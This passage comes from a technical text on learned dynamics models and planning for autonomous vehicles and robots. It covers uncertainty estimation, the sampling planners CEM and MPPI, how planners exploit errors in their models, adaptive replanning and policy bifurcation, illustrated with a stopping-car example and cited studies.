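The car is again 50 m from the line at 20 m/s. The controller continuously requests v²/(2d), up to its limit of 8 m/s², but the brakes deliver only a fraction k of each request. Solving the equations of motion shows that the request rises as the car approaches the line:

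u = 4·(50/d)^(1−k)

With perfect brakes, k is 1 and the request stays at 4 m/s², but if the brakes are weaker, the request climbs slowly at first and steeply near the end. The figures below are calculated for this idealised car, with no delay in the brakes.

| Force delivered | Distance to the line when the request reaches 8 m/s² | Speed at the line | Overrun | Steady request that would have stopped the car at the line |
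|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.05 m | 0.3 m/s | 0.5 cm | 4.4 m/s² |
| 80% | 1.6 m | 2.2 m/s | 0.4 m | 5.0 m/s² |
| 70% | 5.0 m | 4.9 m/s | 2.1 m | 5.7 m/s² |
| 50% | 12.5 m | 10.0 m/s | 12.5 m | 8.0 m/s² |

At 90% of the expected force, feedback corrects the error almost completely. At 70%, the request reaches its limit about 5 m before the line, and the car crosses the line at 4.9 m/s, or nearly 18 km/h. The brakes were strong enough to prevent this, since a planner with the true value of k would have requested 5.7 m/s² from the start and stopped at the line.

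The overrun becomes unavoidable well before the controller requests full braking. At 70% force, full braking gives 5.6 m/s², which can stop the car in time only if it is applied by about 16 m from the line, roughly 2 s after the car starts braking. At that point the controller is requesting 5.6 m/s², and its model still predicts that the car could brake much harder. A correct model is therefore most valuable early, when braking harder can still prevent the overrun.

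### Two kinds of uncertainty

If the planner also has an estimate of how wrong its predictions may be, it can leave a margin for error. Prediction errors come from two sources, which need different remedies.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise that remains however much data engineers collect, such as the effects of gusts and loose stones. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, and more driving in the conditions missing from the data reduces it. A model trained on gentle braking has little epistemic uncertainty about how the vehicle will respond to a braking request of 3 m/s², but a lot about how it will respond to a request of 8 m/s².

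A network can represent noise by predicting a distribution instead of a single value, typically the mean and spread of a bell curve. To represent lack of data, engineers often train an ensemble, a group of networks that start from different random values or are trained on different samples of the log. Their predictions tend to be similar where data are plentiful. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that where the predictions differ, they may be extrapolations.

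A planner can combine the uncertainty from noise with the uncertainty from lack of data by adding their variances. Suppose three networks predict that a full-braking request will produce decelerations of 7.8, 7.0 and 6.2 m/s², each with a noise standard deviation of 0.2 m/s². The noise variance is 0.2² = 0.04, and the variance of the three predictions is about 0.43. The total variance is 0.47, nearly all of it from lack of data, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.7 m/s². The planner could then assume a deceleration two standard deviations below the average prediction, 7.0 − 2 × 0.7 = 5.6 m/s², and brake earlier.

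Agreement between networks is weaker evidence of accuracy than it may seem. If engineers trained all three on dry roads and the inputs don't show whether the road is wet, the speeds and requests the networks receive on a wet road will resemble their training data, so their predictions will agree but be wrong.

Gaussian processes, another common choice, are statistical models that treat nearby inputs as having similar outputs, so their uncertainty normally grows with distance from the data. Schoellig and colleagues fitted one to the height of hilly terrain and left a gap in the measurements. The model gave wide uncertainty bands across the gap, but with badly chosen settings its predictions were biased and overconfident. The researchers then used a Gaussian process to plan for a simulated car with a speed limit, keeping the predicted speed plus β standard deviations below the limit. The car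 broke the limit with β = 0. Raising β to 2 reduced the violations but worsened performance on the driving objective. Adding data in the gap recovered some of the lost performance, with no violations.

### Gibson and colleagues: an off-road vehicle with predicted uncertainty

*Multistep Belief Space Dynamics Learning For Risk-Aware Control* (Gibson, Vlahov and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the most thorough tests on a real vehicle. The researchers fitted a hybrid model to a full-sized Polaris off-road vehicle, which had to reach GPS waypoints across desert, ranch land and coastal scrub without a map.

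The model first uses small fitted models to predict brake pressure, engine speed and steering angle, which all lag behind the commands. Physics equations turn these values into forces, including tyre forces, and a neural network adds a correction. Known geometry then converts the corrected forces into accelerations. The network is an LSTM, a type that carries a memory from one step to the next, and a second LSTM sets its initial memory from the last 0.2 s of driving. A separate, hand-tuned physics model handles the suspension.

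The model predicts a bell curve over the vehicle's position, heading and forward speed. A matrix P, the covariance, records how wide the curve is in each direction and which errors go together. At every step,

P′ = A·P·Aᵀ + Q·Δt.

The matrix A comes from the physics equations and describes how a small error in one quantity affects the others a step later. For example, an uncertainty of 0.5 m/s in speed leads to an uncertainty of 2.5 m in position after 5 s. Q is the noise added at each step. Another network predicts it from the current state and commands, so a fast turn can add more uncertainty than slow driving in a straight line.

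The researchers trained the model on rollouts of 250 steps, or 5 s. The training score penalises predicted spreads that are too narrow or too wide. For a single quantity with error e and predicted spread σ, the score is e²/(2σ²) + ln σ, and lower is better. If the error is 1 m, a predicted spread of 0.1 m scores 47.7, a spread of 10 m scores 2.3, and a spread of 1 m, which matches the error, scores 0.5.

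The planner, a sampling method called MPPI that the next section explains, tests about 18,000 command sequences each time it plans. For every predicted state, it calculates the cost at the centre of the bell curve and at eight points around it, two standard deviations out, and keeps the highest cost. A wide curve therefore doesn't raise the cost in an open field. Beside a tree, some of the eight points land on the trunk, so the planner favours slower sequences with narrower curves.

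For driving, the researchers shrank the predicted uncertainty because the fitted curve describes a vehicle that follows a fixed list of commands for 5 s, whereas the real vehicle replans and corrects its errors. They approximated this effect with hand-tuned feedback terms in A, which they call a heuristic. The margins on the vehicle therefore depended on both hand tuning and the uncertainty fitted to data.

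#### What the ablations found

Gibson and colleagues ran an ablation, removing or changing parts of the model to see how much each one mattered. They retrained many variants on the same driving data. Most variants predicted the motion about equally well and differed mainly in how well the predicted spread matched the actual errors.

The model's structure affected its accuracy more than its size did. Models that corrected the forces did better than models that corrected accelerations directly, even in a version with no physics equations for the forces. Removing A while keeping the physics-based form of the noise gave very poor results. A single network for both the mean and the uncertainty did worse than two networks, even with all its layers doubled in size. A stripped-down version whose main network had a memory of only two values had position errors just 5% larger than the baseline's. Giving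 the network one second of history, instead of starting it with an empty memory, reduced the error at the end of the prediction by 20%.

In the baseline, the models of the brakes, engine and steering stayed fixed while the rest of the model trained. Letting them train too improved the overall score more than any other change, but it doubled the error in predicted engine speed. Training had adjusted that value to help predict the vehicle's motion, so it no longer matched the engine's actual speed. In practice, the researchers would probably keep a penalty on such errors, because without it engineers can't check each part of the model separately.

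#### What happened off road

In the longest test, the vehicle covered about 3.3 km in 8.7 minutes, at an average of 6.2 m/s, through fields, groves and trails. It used no separate driving modes and slowed by itself in tight places. It stopped and reversed at a creek, where reflections from the water had produced a false ditch in its elevation map.

Elsewhere, the vehicle drove up a slope between a tree and a ditch about 1.2 m deep while leaning at 20°. An earlier system that did not predict uncertainty had rolled over into the ditch. In a muddy field, the vehicle slid sideways at up to 5 m/s but hit nothing. The model had no visual information about the ground, so it could not predict the slides, but the sideways margins widened once the sliding began.

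The researchers also drove a trail course twice, changing only how many standard deviations the planner considered. On the first section of about 1.9 km, the vehicle averaged 9.5 m/s with two standard deviations and 10.75 m/s with one. Lowering this number thus increased speed and reduced the margin, although the researchers made only one run at each setting.

These results show the method can work on rough ground, but they don't give a failure rate. The researchers chose examples from places where the vehicle's perception worked well, and they kept some slope-based speed limits and a 13.4 m/s limiter. The model also represents only aleatoric uncertainty. It learned an average level of noise across all the terrain in its data, so its uncertainty estimate doesn't indicate when the ground is unlike any in that data.

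### Learning while driving

A model can also keep learning during operation. *Meta-Learning Online Dynamics Model Adaptation in Off-Road Autonomous Driving* (Levy, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the same type of vehicle. Retraining the whole network would take too long, so the vehicle adjusted only a small set of numbers in the network's last layer. A Kalman filter, a standard method for updating estimates from noisy measurements, changed these numbers five times a second by comparing predicted with measured velocities. Earlier training on 9.5 hours of driving had determined which adjustments were useful and how fast to make them.

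The vehicle drove three laps of a winding course, four times with adaptation and four times without:

| Average per run | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Position error of the 5 s prediction | 4.88 m | 3.10 m |
| Times outside the track limit | 8.0 | 3.3 |
| Times over the rollover limit | 13 | 3.8 |
| Completion time | 154.6 s | 130.9 s |

The adapted vehicle was both faster and safer, but the benefit was less consistent in simulation. On gently sloping ground with many obstacles, it crossed the rollover limit 5.3 times per run, compared with 3.6 without adaptation, although it spent slightly less time over the limit.

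*AD-MPCC* (2026) compares four controllers in a simulated race on a track with slippery stretches. Only the one that fully updated its tyre model while driving finished the lap. The other three crashed on the first slippery stretch.

A model can adapt only if the driving produces informative data. Levy and colleagues note that a straight run on flat ground may vary too little for the model to learn anything. The stopping car has the same problem, because its model can't learn that the brakes deliver only 70% until the car brakes, which leaves about 2 s to adapt. On wet stone, gentle braking would reveal almost nothing about the limit of 4.9 m/s².

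Deliberately trying harder commands would provide the data but could be dangerous. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) instead keep a set of all the models that are plausible under a Gaussian process fitted to the data so far. The controller accepts a plan only if every model in the set predicts that the vehicle will respect its limits and end in a region already known to be safe. Among the acceptable plans, it looks for one that passes through states where the models' predictions still differ. The new measurements shrink the set, so more plans become acceptable.

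Suppose the data so far are consistent with any k from 0.6 to 1 for the stopping car. To stop before the line for every k in that range, a plan has to start by requesting at least 6.7 m/s². If measurements narrow the range to between 0.69 and 0.71, an initial request of 5.8 m/s² is enough.

Prajapat and colleagues prove that, with a probability the designer chooses, the system never violates its limits and reaches near-optimal performance in finite time. In simulated car racing and drone flight, their method accumulated about a tenth as much tracking shortfall as two simpler strategies. Calculating one control sequence for the car took about 32 ms.

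The proof assumes that the designer knows an initial safe region, a firm limit on the noise, and a bound on how irregular the true dynamics can be. It also assumes that the true dynamics don't change. If rain begins halfway through a drive, measurements from the dry road may already have removed the correct model from the set. When L is above 1, the time that the proof allows for learning grows exponentially with the planning horizon.

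## How a planner searches for a command and exploits errors in its model

A learned model predicts where a sequence of commands will take the car, but the planner still has to find a good sequence. This has been easy for the stopping car so far, because it brakes at one constant level and a formula gives the best level. A planner can generally choose a new level at every step, so a 5 s plan with 0.1 s steps contains 50 braking values. Even a brake with only two settings allows 2^50 sequences, about 10^15, and a brake with a continuous range allows infinitely many.

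The planner can't score them all, so it has to solve an optimisation problem. It looks for the commands u₀ to u_{H−1} that minimise the total predicted cost

J = c(x₀, u₀) + … + c(x_{H−1}, u_{H−1}) + φ(x_H),

where x_{t+1} = f̂(x_t, u_t) and every command lies between 0 and 8 m/s². Here H is the number of steps in the horizon, f̂ is the learned model, c is the cost of one step and φ is the cost of the final state. If the model is linear and the costs are quadratic, J has a single valley and standard solvers find its lowest point reliably. With a neural network as the model, J can have many valleys, known as local optima. A planner that reaches the bottom of one usually has no way to tell whether another is deeper.

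### CEM: sample, keep the best, sample again

The cross-entropy method (CEM) starts with a bell curve over possible commands. It samples commands from the curve, uses the model to predict how well each would perform, keeps the best few and fits a new bell curve to them. After several rounds, it returns the centre of the last curve or the best command it sampled.

Suppose the stopping car is 50 m from the line and moving at 20 m/s. One round of the search might draw these six braking levels. The cost of each is how far from the line the car stops, whether short of it or past it.

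| Sampled braking | Predicted stopping distance | Position at standstill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s² | never stops | none (worst score) |
| 1 m/s² | 200 m | 150 m past the line |
| 3 m/s² | 66.7 m | 16.7 m past |
| 4 m/s² | 50 m | on the line |
| 5 m/s² | 40 m | 10 m short |
| 7 m/s² | 28.6 m | 21.4 m short |

The planner keeps 4 and 5 m/s². Their average is 4.5 and their standard deviation is 0.5, so it draws the next samples from a curve with that centre and spread. Suppose they are 3.7, 4.1, 4.3, 4.6, 4.9 and 5.2. The best two are now 4.1 and 4.3, which stop the car 1.2 m and 3.5 m short. The centre moves to 4.2 and the spread shrinks to 0.1.

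The first round had already sampled the exact answer, 4 m/s², but averaging it with 5 moved the search away. After the second round, 4 m/s² lies two standard deviations from the centre, so few samples will land there. CEM gets stuck in this way when the spread shrinks before the centre reaches a good region, because later rounds then only refine a poor answer.

The result also depends on which samples the planner happens to draw. If the first six had been 1, 2, 3.5, 4.5, 6 and 8 m/s², the planner would have kept 3.5 and 4.5 and centred the next round on 4.0. After one round, the requests differ by 0.5 m/s² even though the car's state is the same in both cases. Real planners use hundreds of samples, which reduces this variation but doesn't remove it.

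### MPPI: a weighted average of all samples

Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) also samples command sequences, but instead of keeping a few, it averages them all and gives the cheaper ones more weight. The planner takes the plan from its previous update, shifts it forward by one step, and adds random noise to produce K candidates. If S_k is the predicted cost of candidate k and S_min the lowest cost among them, the weights are

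w_k = exp(−(S_k − S_min)/λ) / Σ_j exp(−(S_j − S_min)/λ)

and each command in the plan changes to

u_t + Σ_k w_k·ε_{k,t},

where ε_{k,t} is the noise in candidate k at step t. Subtracting S_min doesn't change the weights. It only stops the computer from rounding all of them to zero when the costs are large.

The number λ, often called the temperature, controls how selective the average is. With the six samples in the table and λ = 10 m, 4 m/s² gets 60% of the weight, 5 gets 22%, 3 gets 11% and 7 gets 7%, so the request is 4.3 m/s². With λ = 2 m, almost all the weight falls on the best sample and the request is 4.01 m/s². *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control* (Williams, Drews and colleagues, 2017) explains that too low a λ leaves nearly every sample with almost no weight, and the plan can then jump between solutions instead of settling on one, even though a low λ looks better in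 this example. A very high λ gives nearly the plain average of good and bad samples.

In theory, MPPI would achieve the best possible average if the planner could evaluate infinitely many samples. Williams and colleagues note that with a finite number, the search can appear stuck in a local optimum simply because no sample landed anywhere better. The randomness also makes the commands chatter, so Williams and colleagues smooth the plan by fitting a polynomial through neighbouring commands before sending the first one to the car.

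CEM and MPPI can fail when there are two separate good answers. If a car can pass an obstacle by steering left or right, the average of the two commands sends it into the obstacle. *Continuous Monte Carlo Graph Search* (Kujanpää, Babadi and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this weakness with a small test in which a planner picks five numbers in turn. It earns half the reward if every number is above 1 or below −1, and the full reward if they also all have the same sign. CEM earned the full reward in 57% of runs and less than half in 26%. Drawing sequences at random and keeping the best earned the full reward in 89% of runs.

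It is less clear how often this matters in practice. Williams, Wagener and colleagues raise the same concern about MPPI in *Information Theoretic MPC for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, but their simulated drone flew through a field of obstacles without apparent difficulty. One likely reason is that MPPI samples around its previous plan, so once that plan passes an obstacle on the left, most new candidates do too.

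### Gradient descent through the model

A neural network is differentiable, so a planner can calculate how the predicted cost would change if it adjusted each command slightly. These rates of change form the gradient. Gradient descent starts from an initial sequence of commands and repeatedly moves each one a small step in the direction that lowers the cost. It returns one refined sequence and, unlike a sampling method, always returns the same one for a given initial sequence and state.

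For the stopping car, let the cost be half the squared distance from the line, ½(200/a − 50)², where a is the braking level. At a = 3 the slope is about −370, and a step size of 0.002 moves the request to 3.74 m/s², a sensible improvement. At a = 1 the slope is −30,000, and the same step size moves the request to 61 m/s², far beyond what any brake can deliver. Williams and colleagues cite the difficulty of tuning step sizes in real time as a reason to prefer their sampling method.

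Gradient descent also finds only a local minimum, which depends on the command sequence it starts from. If the initial sequence steers left of an obstacle, the final one normally will too, even if the right side is much safer. Gradient descent also needs a cost that changes smoothly. A fixed penalty for crossing the stop line is constant on either side of the line, so its gradient there is zero and can't guide changes to the commands. Sampling methods only compare costs, so they can use such penalties directly.

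### Tree search over sampled commands

Game programs for chess and Go often use Monte Carlo tree search. In each round, the program follows the most promising branches of a tree of moves, adds a new branch, estimates how good it is by playing random moves from there, and updates the scores of the branches it followed. When time runs out, it plays the first move of the best branch. A planner using this search can put passing an obstacle on the left and passing it on the right in separate branches, so it doesn't have to average the two.

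A brake can be set to infinitely many levels, so a tree search can't try them all. Progressive widening, a common solution, starts with a few sampled commands and adds more as the search returns to the same point. The tree still grows quickly. Choosing among five braking levels every 0.1 s gives about 10 million sequences after 1 s and about 10^35 after 5 s. If the search runs out of time before it looks far enough ahead, it has the same weakness as a planner with a short horizon.

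Kujanpää and colleagues limit this growth by grouping similar predicted states, which turns the tree into a graph with a capped number of points at each step. In their five-number test, the method earned the full reward in 99% of runs. On seven simulated control tasks with models learned from images, it averaged 856 points, against 815 for CEM with the same computing time. With a learned model, their planner returns the average of several top-scoring commands instead of the single best, because the best score may come from an error in the model, but that average can again fall between two good options.

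### Deadlines

All these methods have to finish before the next command is due. A planner that updates 40 times a second has 25 ms to predict and compare its candidates. Graphics processors help because they can run many predictions in parallel. In *Back on Track* (Crosby, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one 16-step prediction takes 9.5 ms, but 256 run together take only 44 ms.

The size of the model affects planning time most. A full planning cycle in that system takes 108 ms. Crosby and colleagues compare this with two robot systems that generate video of possible futures, which need about 2 s and 20 s for each intervention. Unlike a robot arm, a moving car can't pause while its planner works. At 20 m/s, it travels about 2 m in 108 ms, 40 m in 2 s and 400 m in 20 s. Even the 2 s planner would give the stopping car its first command only 10 m before the line.

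### AutoRally: an early test on a real vehicle

In 2017, Williams, Wagener and colleagues showed that MPPI could drive a real vehicle using a neural network as its model. Their car, AutoRally, is a fifth the size of a normal car and weighs about 22 kg. It drove on an oval dirt track about 3 m wide and 30 m across. The network had only 1,412 parameters, which they fitted to about 30 minutes of human driving that included zigzags, hard braking and deliberate slides.

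Forty times a second, the planner sampled 1,200 sequences of steering and throttle commands and predicted 2.5 s ahead for each, which required 4.8 million model calls per second. It penalised sequences predicted to leave the centre of the track, deviate from a target speed or slide at too large an angle, and added a very large extra penalty for a crash.

The car completed 45 laps at a target speed of 9 m/s. Retraining the model on data from those laps brought no noticeable improvement. The researchers then allowed larger slides and raised the target speed in steps. The average lap took 10.3 s at a target of 10 m/s and 9.7 s at 13 m/s, although the car never went faster than 8.7 m/s in any of these tests. It completed every run up to a target of 12 m/s and two of three at 13 m/s. At the higher targets it slid through the corners under power, although no term in the cost function rewarded this.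 The model, cost function and search produced the behaviour together, so an engineer could not have predicted it from the cost function alone.

A longer study by Williams, Drews and colleagues covered more than 1,700 laps and compared MPPI with a version of CEM. With the neural network as the model, the shares of successful laps were:

| Target speed | MPPI, anticlockwise | MPPI, clockwise | CEM, anticlockwise | CEM, clockwise |
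|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 8.5 m/s | 100% | 100% | 91% | 85% |
| 11 m/s | 100% | 76% | 66% | under 50% |

The researchers attribute CEM's failures to the way it averages samples. CEM weighted the best 20% equally, even when some of those left the track, whereas MPPI could give such samples almost no weight. CEM also drove faster at each target speed, but speed alone doesn't explain the difference in failures, because MPPI with an 11 m/s target lapped anticlockwise in 9.3 s without a failure, while CEM with an 8.5 m/s target took 10.7 s and failed on 9% of laps.

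MPPI's 24% failure rate in the clockwise direction had a different cause. The model predicted that the car would turn too sharply at high speed, but it actually turned too little. The human driver had probably handled the car differently in the two directions, so the data described one better than the other. Although the planner replanned 40 times a second, the car kept running wide in much the same way because every new plan used the same wrong model.

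The tests also showed that a cost function that works in simulation can fail on a real car. The researchers wanted a large penalty for leaving the track, but when the penalty was the same at every step, a bump could push all the sampled paths off the track, so nearly every sample was rejected and the search became unstable. They made the penalty smaller for later steps, so a path that left the track only near the end of the horizon could still contribute. They also let a small share of samples ignore the previous plan, so the search could start afresh after a disturbance.

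According to *AutoRally An open platform for aggressive autonomous driving* (2018), MPPI went on to drive the car several hundred kilometres around the track.

### Why a search finds the model's errors

A model's average error on recorded driving can be small while its error on the commands the planner chooses is large. The planner keeps the commands with the lowest predicted cost, and a command's predicted cost can be low either because the command is good or because the model underestimates its cost.

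Suppose that every candidate plan has a true cost of 10 and that the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The best of 10 candidates will have a predicted cost of about 8.5 on average, and the best of 1,000 about 6.8. The longer search appears to have found a much better plan, but the true cost is still 10. When candidates differ in quality, the search can replace a good plan with a worse one whose cost the model underestimates more.

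The brake model from the previous section predicts a deceleration of 5.9 m/s² for a full-braking request, although the tyres start to slide at 5 m/s². Suppose the planner's objective rewards reaching the line quickly. The planner then chooses to hold 20 m/s for another 16 m and brake fully, which it predicts will stop the car at the line after 4.2 s, instead of the 5 s that steady braking takes. The car actually overruns the line by 6 m. Gentler plans, for which the model is accurate, were available, but the search rejected them because the model's error made the late, hard stop look better. Replanning can't correct the mistake once full braking has begun, because the car can't brake any harder.

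Planners don't exploit model errors in every system. In simulations by Williams, Wagener and colleagues, a learned model's prediction of a drone's position was off by about 1.5 m after 2.5 s, but planning with the model still came within 10% of the performance with a perfect model.

### Longer searches, worse plans

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often a planner's search ends in a command that exploits errors in its model. They compare the problem to adversarial examples, which are images optimised until a classifier confidently mislabels them. They ran all their tests in simulation.

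The researchers used three published world models, which predict a scene's future in a compressed internal form. The planner receives an image of the goal and searches for commands whose predicted result is closest to it. In the Wall task, an agent must move through a door between two rooms. The cross-entropy method (CEM) sampled 300 command sequences in each of 30 iterations and kept the best 30. After every iteration, the researchers carried out the current plan from the same starting point to see whether it actually reached the goal.

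When a planner used a model called DINO-WM on 148 Wall problems, its success rate rose to 0.56 after 11 search iterations, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60. The predicted cost kept falling throughout. The final plan failed on 52% of the problems that at least one iteration had solved. In every case where the two plans could be compared, the failing plan had a lower predicted cost than the plan that had worked.

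Tian and colleagues then tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems already solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%. The worst result was for MPPI on the Wall task. The seven combinations included all three models, so the problem isn't specific to one planner or one model.

The researchers executed 50 candidate plans from a single iteration and compared their predicted and true costs. On the Wall task, about 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates also appeared in their true costs at iteration 10, but only 44% did at iteration 20. By then the remaining candidates had such similar predicted costs that CEM was choosing among them mostly by the model's errors.

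On the Wall task, those errors were traced to a fault in the training data. The images showed the agent moving two units for each unit of command, but the stored positions recorded only one. The model therefore underestimated how far a command would move the agent, and the planner chose commands that were too large. The model's error on held-out data looked normal because those data contained the same fault. Further training on corrected positions raised the success rate to 0.82. The fault probably makes Wall an unusually bad case, but plans can deteriorate on other tasks too.

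#### Limits and warning scores help only partly

As a precaution, a planner can clip every command to the range in the training data. This raised success from 0.39 to 0.52 on the Wall task, but lowered it from 0.64 to 0.61 on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, and from 0.77 to 0.70 on TwoRoom, another two-room task. On Cube, only 3% of the commands were outside the range before clipping. The bad plans consisted almost entirely of commands within that range, but the model wrongly predicted the effect of combining them.

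A planner might also try to detect a bad plan from the model's own output. Several scores computed from this output did poorly on plans that came after a successful one. On a scale where 0.5 is a random guess and 1 is perfect separation of failures from successes, the predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube, and the best score based on how unusual the predicted states were reached only 0.63. Good and bad plans looked alike because the search had already selected plans whose predicted ending looked like the goal.

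#### The round-trip check

Tian and colleagues instead checked whether the planned commands matched the motion the model predicted from them. They trained a small network to estimate the sum of the commands between two consecutive states. It estimates only the sum because each prediction step covers five commands, and many combinations of five can lead to the same state. During the search, the planner adds a penalty that grows with the difference between this estimate and the sum of the planned commands.

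This round-trip check raised the success rate on the Wall task after 30 iterations from 0.39 to 0.76, without retraining the world model. The rate rose from 0.64 to 0.79 on Cube, and from 0.56 to 0.94 on Wall with MPPI and a different world model. The check added at most 3.1% to planning time.

The check brought no significant gain for planners that had rarely lost solved problems, and in one of those cases success fell from 0.67 to 0.52. Tian and colleagues therefore recommend first measuring how often a planner loses solved problems. The check also can't reveal an error that both networks share. If both had learned only from dry roads, the small network would recover a request of 8 m/s² from the predicted motion, and the check would detect no error, even on wet stone.

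### Remedies and evidence from real robots

An older remedy is to make the planner account for the model's uncertainty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials*, from 2018, used an ensemble of networks and predicted many paths for each candidate plan, dividing the paths among the networks. A plan that works under only one network then scores badly. For example, the three networks in the previous section predicted that full braking would slow the car at 7.8, 7.0 or 6.2 m/s². Only the first network predicts that the car will stop in time if full braking starts 26 m before the line, but all three predict that it will if braking starts at 33 m.

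Tian and colleagues tried a related method that penalizes disagreement among five networks. It raised success on the Wall task to 0.61, well below the 0.76 from the round-trip check. Four of the five networks had been retrained, presumably on the same faulty positions, so this result fits the earlier warning that networks can agree and all be wrong.

Another approach is to search only near behaviour the model has seen. Crosby and colleagues apply this to robot arms that already have a learned policy. When a monitor estimates that the policy has stopped making progress, CEM searches for a short correction, the robot carries it out, and the policy takes over again. CEM centres its samples on the command the policy proposed and varies them as commands varied in recorded motions. On four simulated tasks, replacing this sampling scheme with generic smooth noise lowered average success from 80.9%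 to 76.2%. Crosby and colleagues say their sampling reduces exploitation of model errors but doesn't eliminate it.

In a test of the method, a real Franka arm had to open a lunchbox with a cloth lid from varied starting positions. The policy alone succeeded in 40% of 120 trials, and with the planner it succeeded in 60% of 50 trials. With so few trials, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 36 percentage points. The monitor stayed inactive in 16 of the 50 trials, and all 16 succeeded. The planner intervened in the other 34, and 14 of those succeeded. All 20 failures came after the planner had intervened, so detecting trouble was not the main limitation.

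A larger simulated test shows that interventions can also do harm. Across 3,000 pairs of trials with identical starting conditions, the planner turned 369 failures into successes and 102 successes into failures. In one task, the world model wrongly predicted that the gripper had grasped a thin wine bottle, and the resulting plans sometimes tipped the bottle over.

Restricting a planner to familiar commands can be dangerous in a car. If the recorded driving contains only gentle braking, the planner won't rely on an untested prediction that the car can slow down at 8 m/s², but it also won't brake fully when a child runs into the road.

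#### Replanning, and when to do it

Replanning limits the damage from a bad plan by replacing it early. In the Wall task's usual setup, the search stops after 10 iterations, before the plans deteriorate, and the agent can plan a second time. The success rate after the second plan was 0.88 without the round-trip check and 0.89 with it. Replanning helped less on Cube, where the success rate was 0.70 without the check and 0.81 with it. A second plan is useful only if the agent can still recover from the first.

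Replanning at every step also takes a lot of computing. Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *AdaReP*, keep following a plan while the measured state stays close to the predicted one, and replan when the difference exceeds a tolerance

ε = ε₀·exp(−α·d)·exp(−β·L̂).

Here d is the recent average difference between prediction and measurement, L̂ estimates how strongly the state reacts to commands, and the designer chooses ε₀, α and β. The tolerance shrinks when predictions have been poor or when small commands have large effects. When a robot pushes a door, for example, a small movement near the hinge swings the door much further than the same movement at the handle, so an outdated plan is more dangerous there.

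Suppose the plan for the stopping car is to brake at 4 m/s², but worn brakes deliver only 3. The gap between measured and predicted speed then grows by 0.1 m/s every tenth of a second. With a tolerance of 0.2 m/s, the controller replans after about 0.2 s. With a tolerance of 1 m/s, it replans after about 1 s, when the car already needs to brake at 4.6 m/s² instead of 4. Cheng and colleagues found that no single fixed tolerance or schedule suited all their simulated tasks. Reusing a plan for a long time worked in some tasks but made failure much more common in others.

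On a real Franka arm, they compared this adaptive method with replanning at every step, in 50 trials each of opening a door or moving a T-shaped block:

| Task | Successes in 10 trials, replanning every step | Successes in 10 trials, adaptive | Model queries per trial, every step | Model queries per trial, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open door to 90° | 9 | 9 | 159,000 | 14,000 |
| Open door to 180° | 6 | 7 | 198,000 | 24,000 |
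| Move block | 8 | 8 | 345,000 | 60,000 |
| Rotate block | 6 | 7 | 407,000 | 64,000 |
| Move and rotate block | 5 | 5 | 834,000 | 115,000 |

The adaptive method succeeded 36 times and the standard one 34 times, a difference too small to be meaningful, but the adaptive method used over 80% fewer model queries. A planner could use the time saved to meet its deadlines or to run a larger model. The adaptive method depends on good measurements, and when the researchers added noise or blur to the images in simulation, it replanned more often than necessary and lost much of its advantage.

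Replanning at every step still failed in 16 of the 50 trials on the real arm, and outdated plans can't explain those failures.

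## Why learned controllers can be hard to predict

A policy avoids the search that leads planners to exploit errors in their models, and anyone with a copy of the network can calculate its response to a given state. Its driving can still be hard to predict for three reasons. The best command may change abruptly between two nearly identical states. Small errors in imitating a policy may grow as the car drives. The controller and vehicle together may also be chaotic.

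### When the best command jumps

Suppose a car approaches an obstacle in the middle of the road. The shortest way round is on the left if the car starts slightly left of centre, and on the right if it starts slightly right. The best steering angle therefore jumps from left to right at the centre. An ordinary neural network computes a continuous function, which can't jump, so if it steers left from some positions and right from others, it has to steer straight ahead from some position in between.

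Let y be the car's starting position in metres left of the centre, and p(y) its sideways position when it reaches the obstacle. With a continuous policy, a tiny change in y changes the path only slightly, so p has no jumps. Suppose the car must be at least 2 m from the centre to clear the obstacle. If p = 2.5 when y = 1 and p = −2.5 when y = −1, then p takes every value between −2.5 and 2.5 as y goes from −1 to 1. The car hits the obstacle from every start that gives a p between −2 and 2.

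A steeper policy narrows this band of starting positions but can't remove it. If p changes 400 times as fast as y near the centre, the band is 1 cm wide. When testers choose starting positions at random across 3 m of road, each test has a 1 in 300 chance of landing in the band, and there is a 72% chance that 100 tests all miss it.

Zou, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated the problem with a simulated car. The car had to pass a stationary obstacle in one task, and either pass ahead of a crossing vehicle or yield to it in the other. A leading algorithm with a continuous policy seemed safe when they tested it from random starts. But when they started the car at the centre and 1 cm to either side, the policy blended the two manoeuvres and broke the safety limit. They suggest that earlier studies overlooked such failures because the dangerous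 starts were rare.

They also drove a small warehouse robot towards a square obstacle at 0.3 m/s. With the continuous policy, the robot avoided the obstacle when starting from the sides but hit it when starting from the centre. This shows that the failure can happen on hardware, but we can't tell from one slow robot how often it would happen on a road.

A continuous policy can avoid the problem by always passing the obstacle on the same side, though this means a longer detour from some starts. Zou and colleagues prove that this doesn't work when the possible starts surround the obstacle and the goal lies to one side. The starts then resemble a loop of string around a post. A continuous policy moves the loop without cutting it, so it can't bring the whole loop to the goal without dragging some of it across the post. Cars on a road approach an obstacle from one direction, so a safe continuous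 policy usually exists for them, but training may not find it because the detours lower its score.

As a remedy, Zou and colleagues propose a network that outputs several weighted bell curves. The controller executes the centre of the curve with the largest weight, so the command can jump when another curve's weight becomes the largest. In their tests, this policy avoided the obstacle from every starting position, including the centre, but it was harder to predict there because a difference of 1 cm decided which side the car took. Sensor noise could make such a controller alternate between left and right until the car has no room to pass on either side. Designers can prevent this with hysteresis, as in a thermostat, by making the controller keep its chosen side until the other is clearly better.

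### Averaging what drivers did

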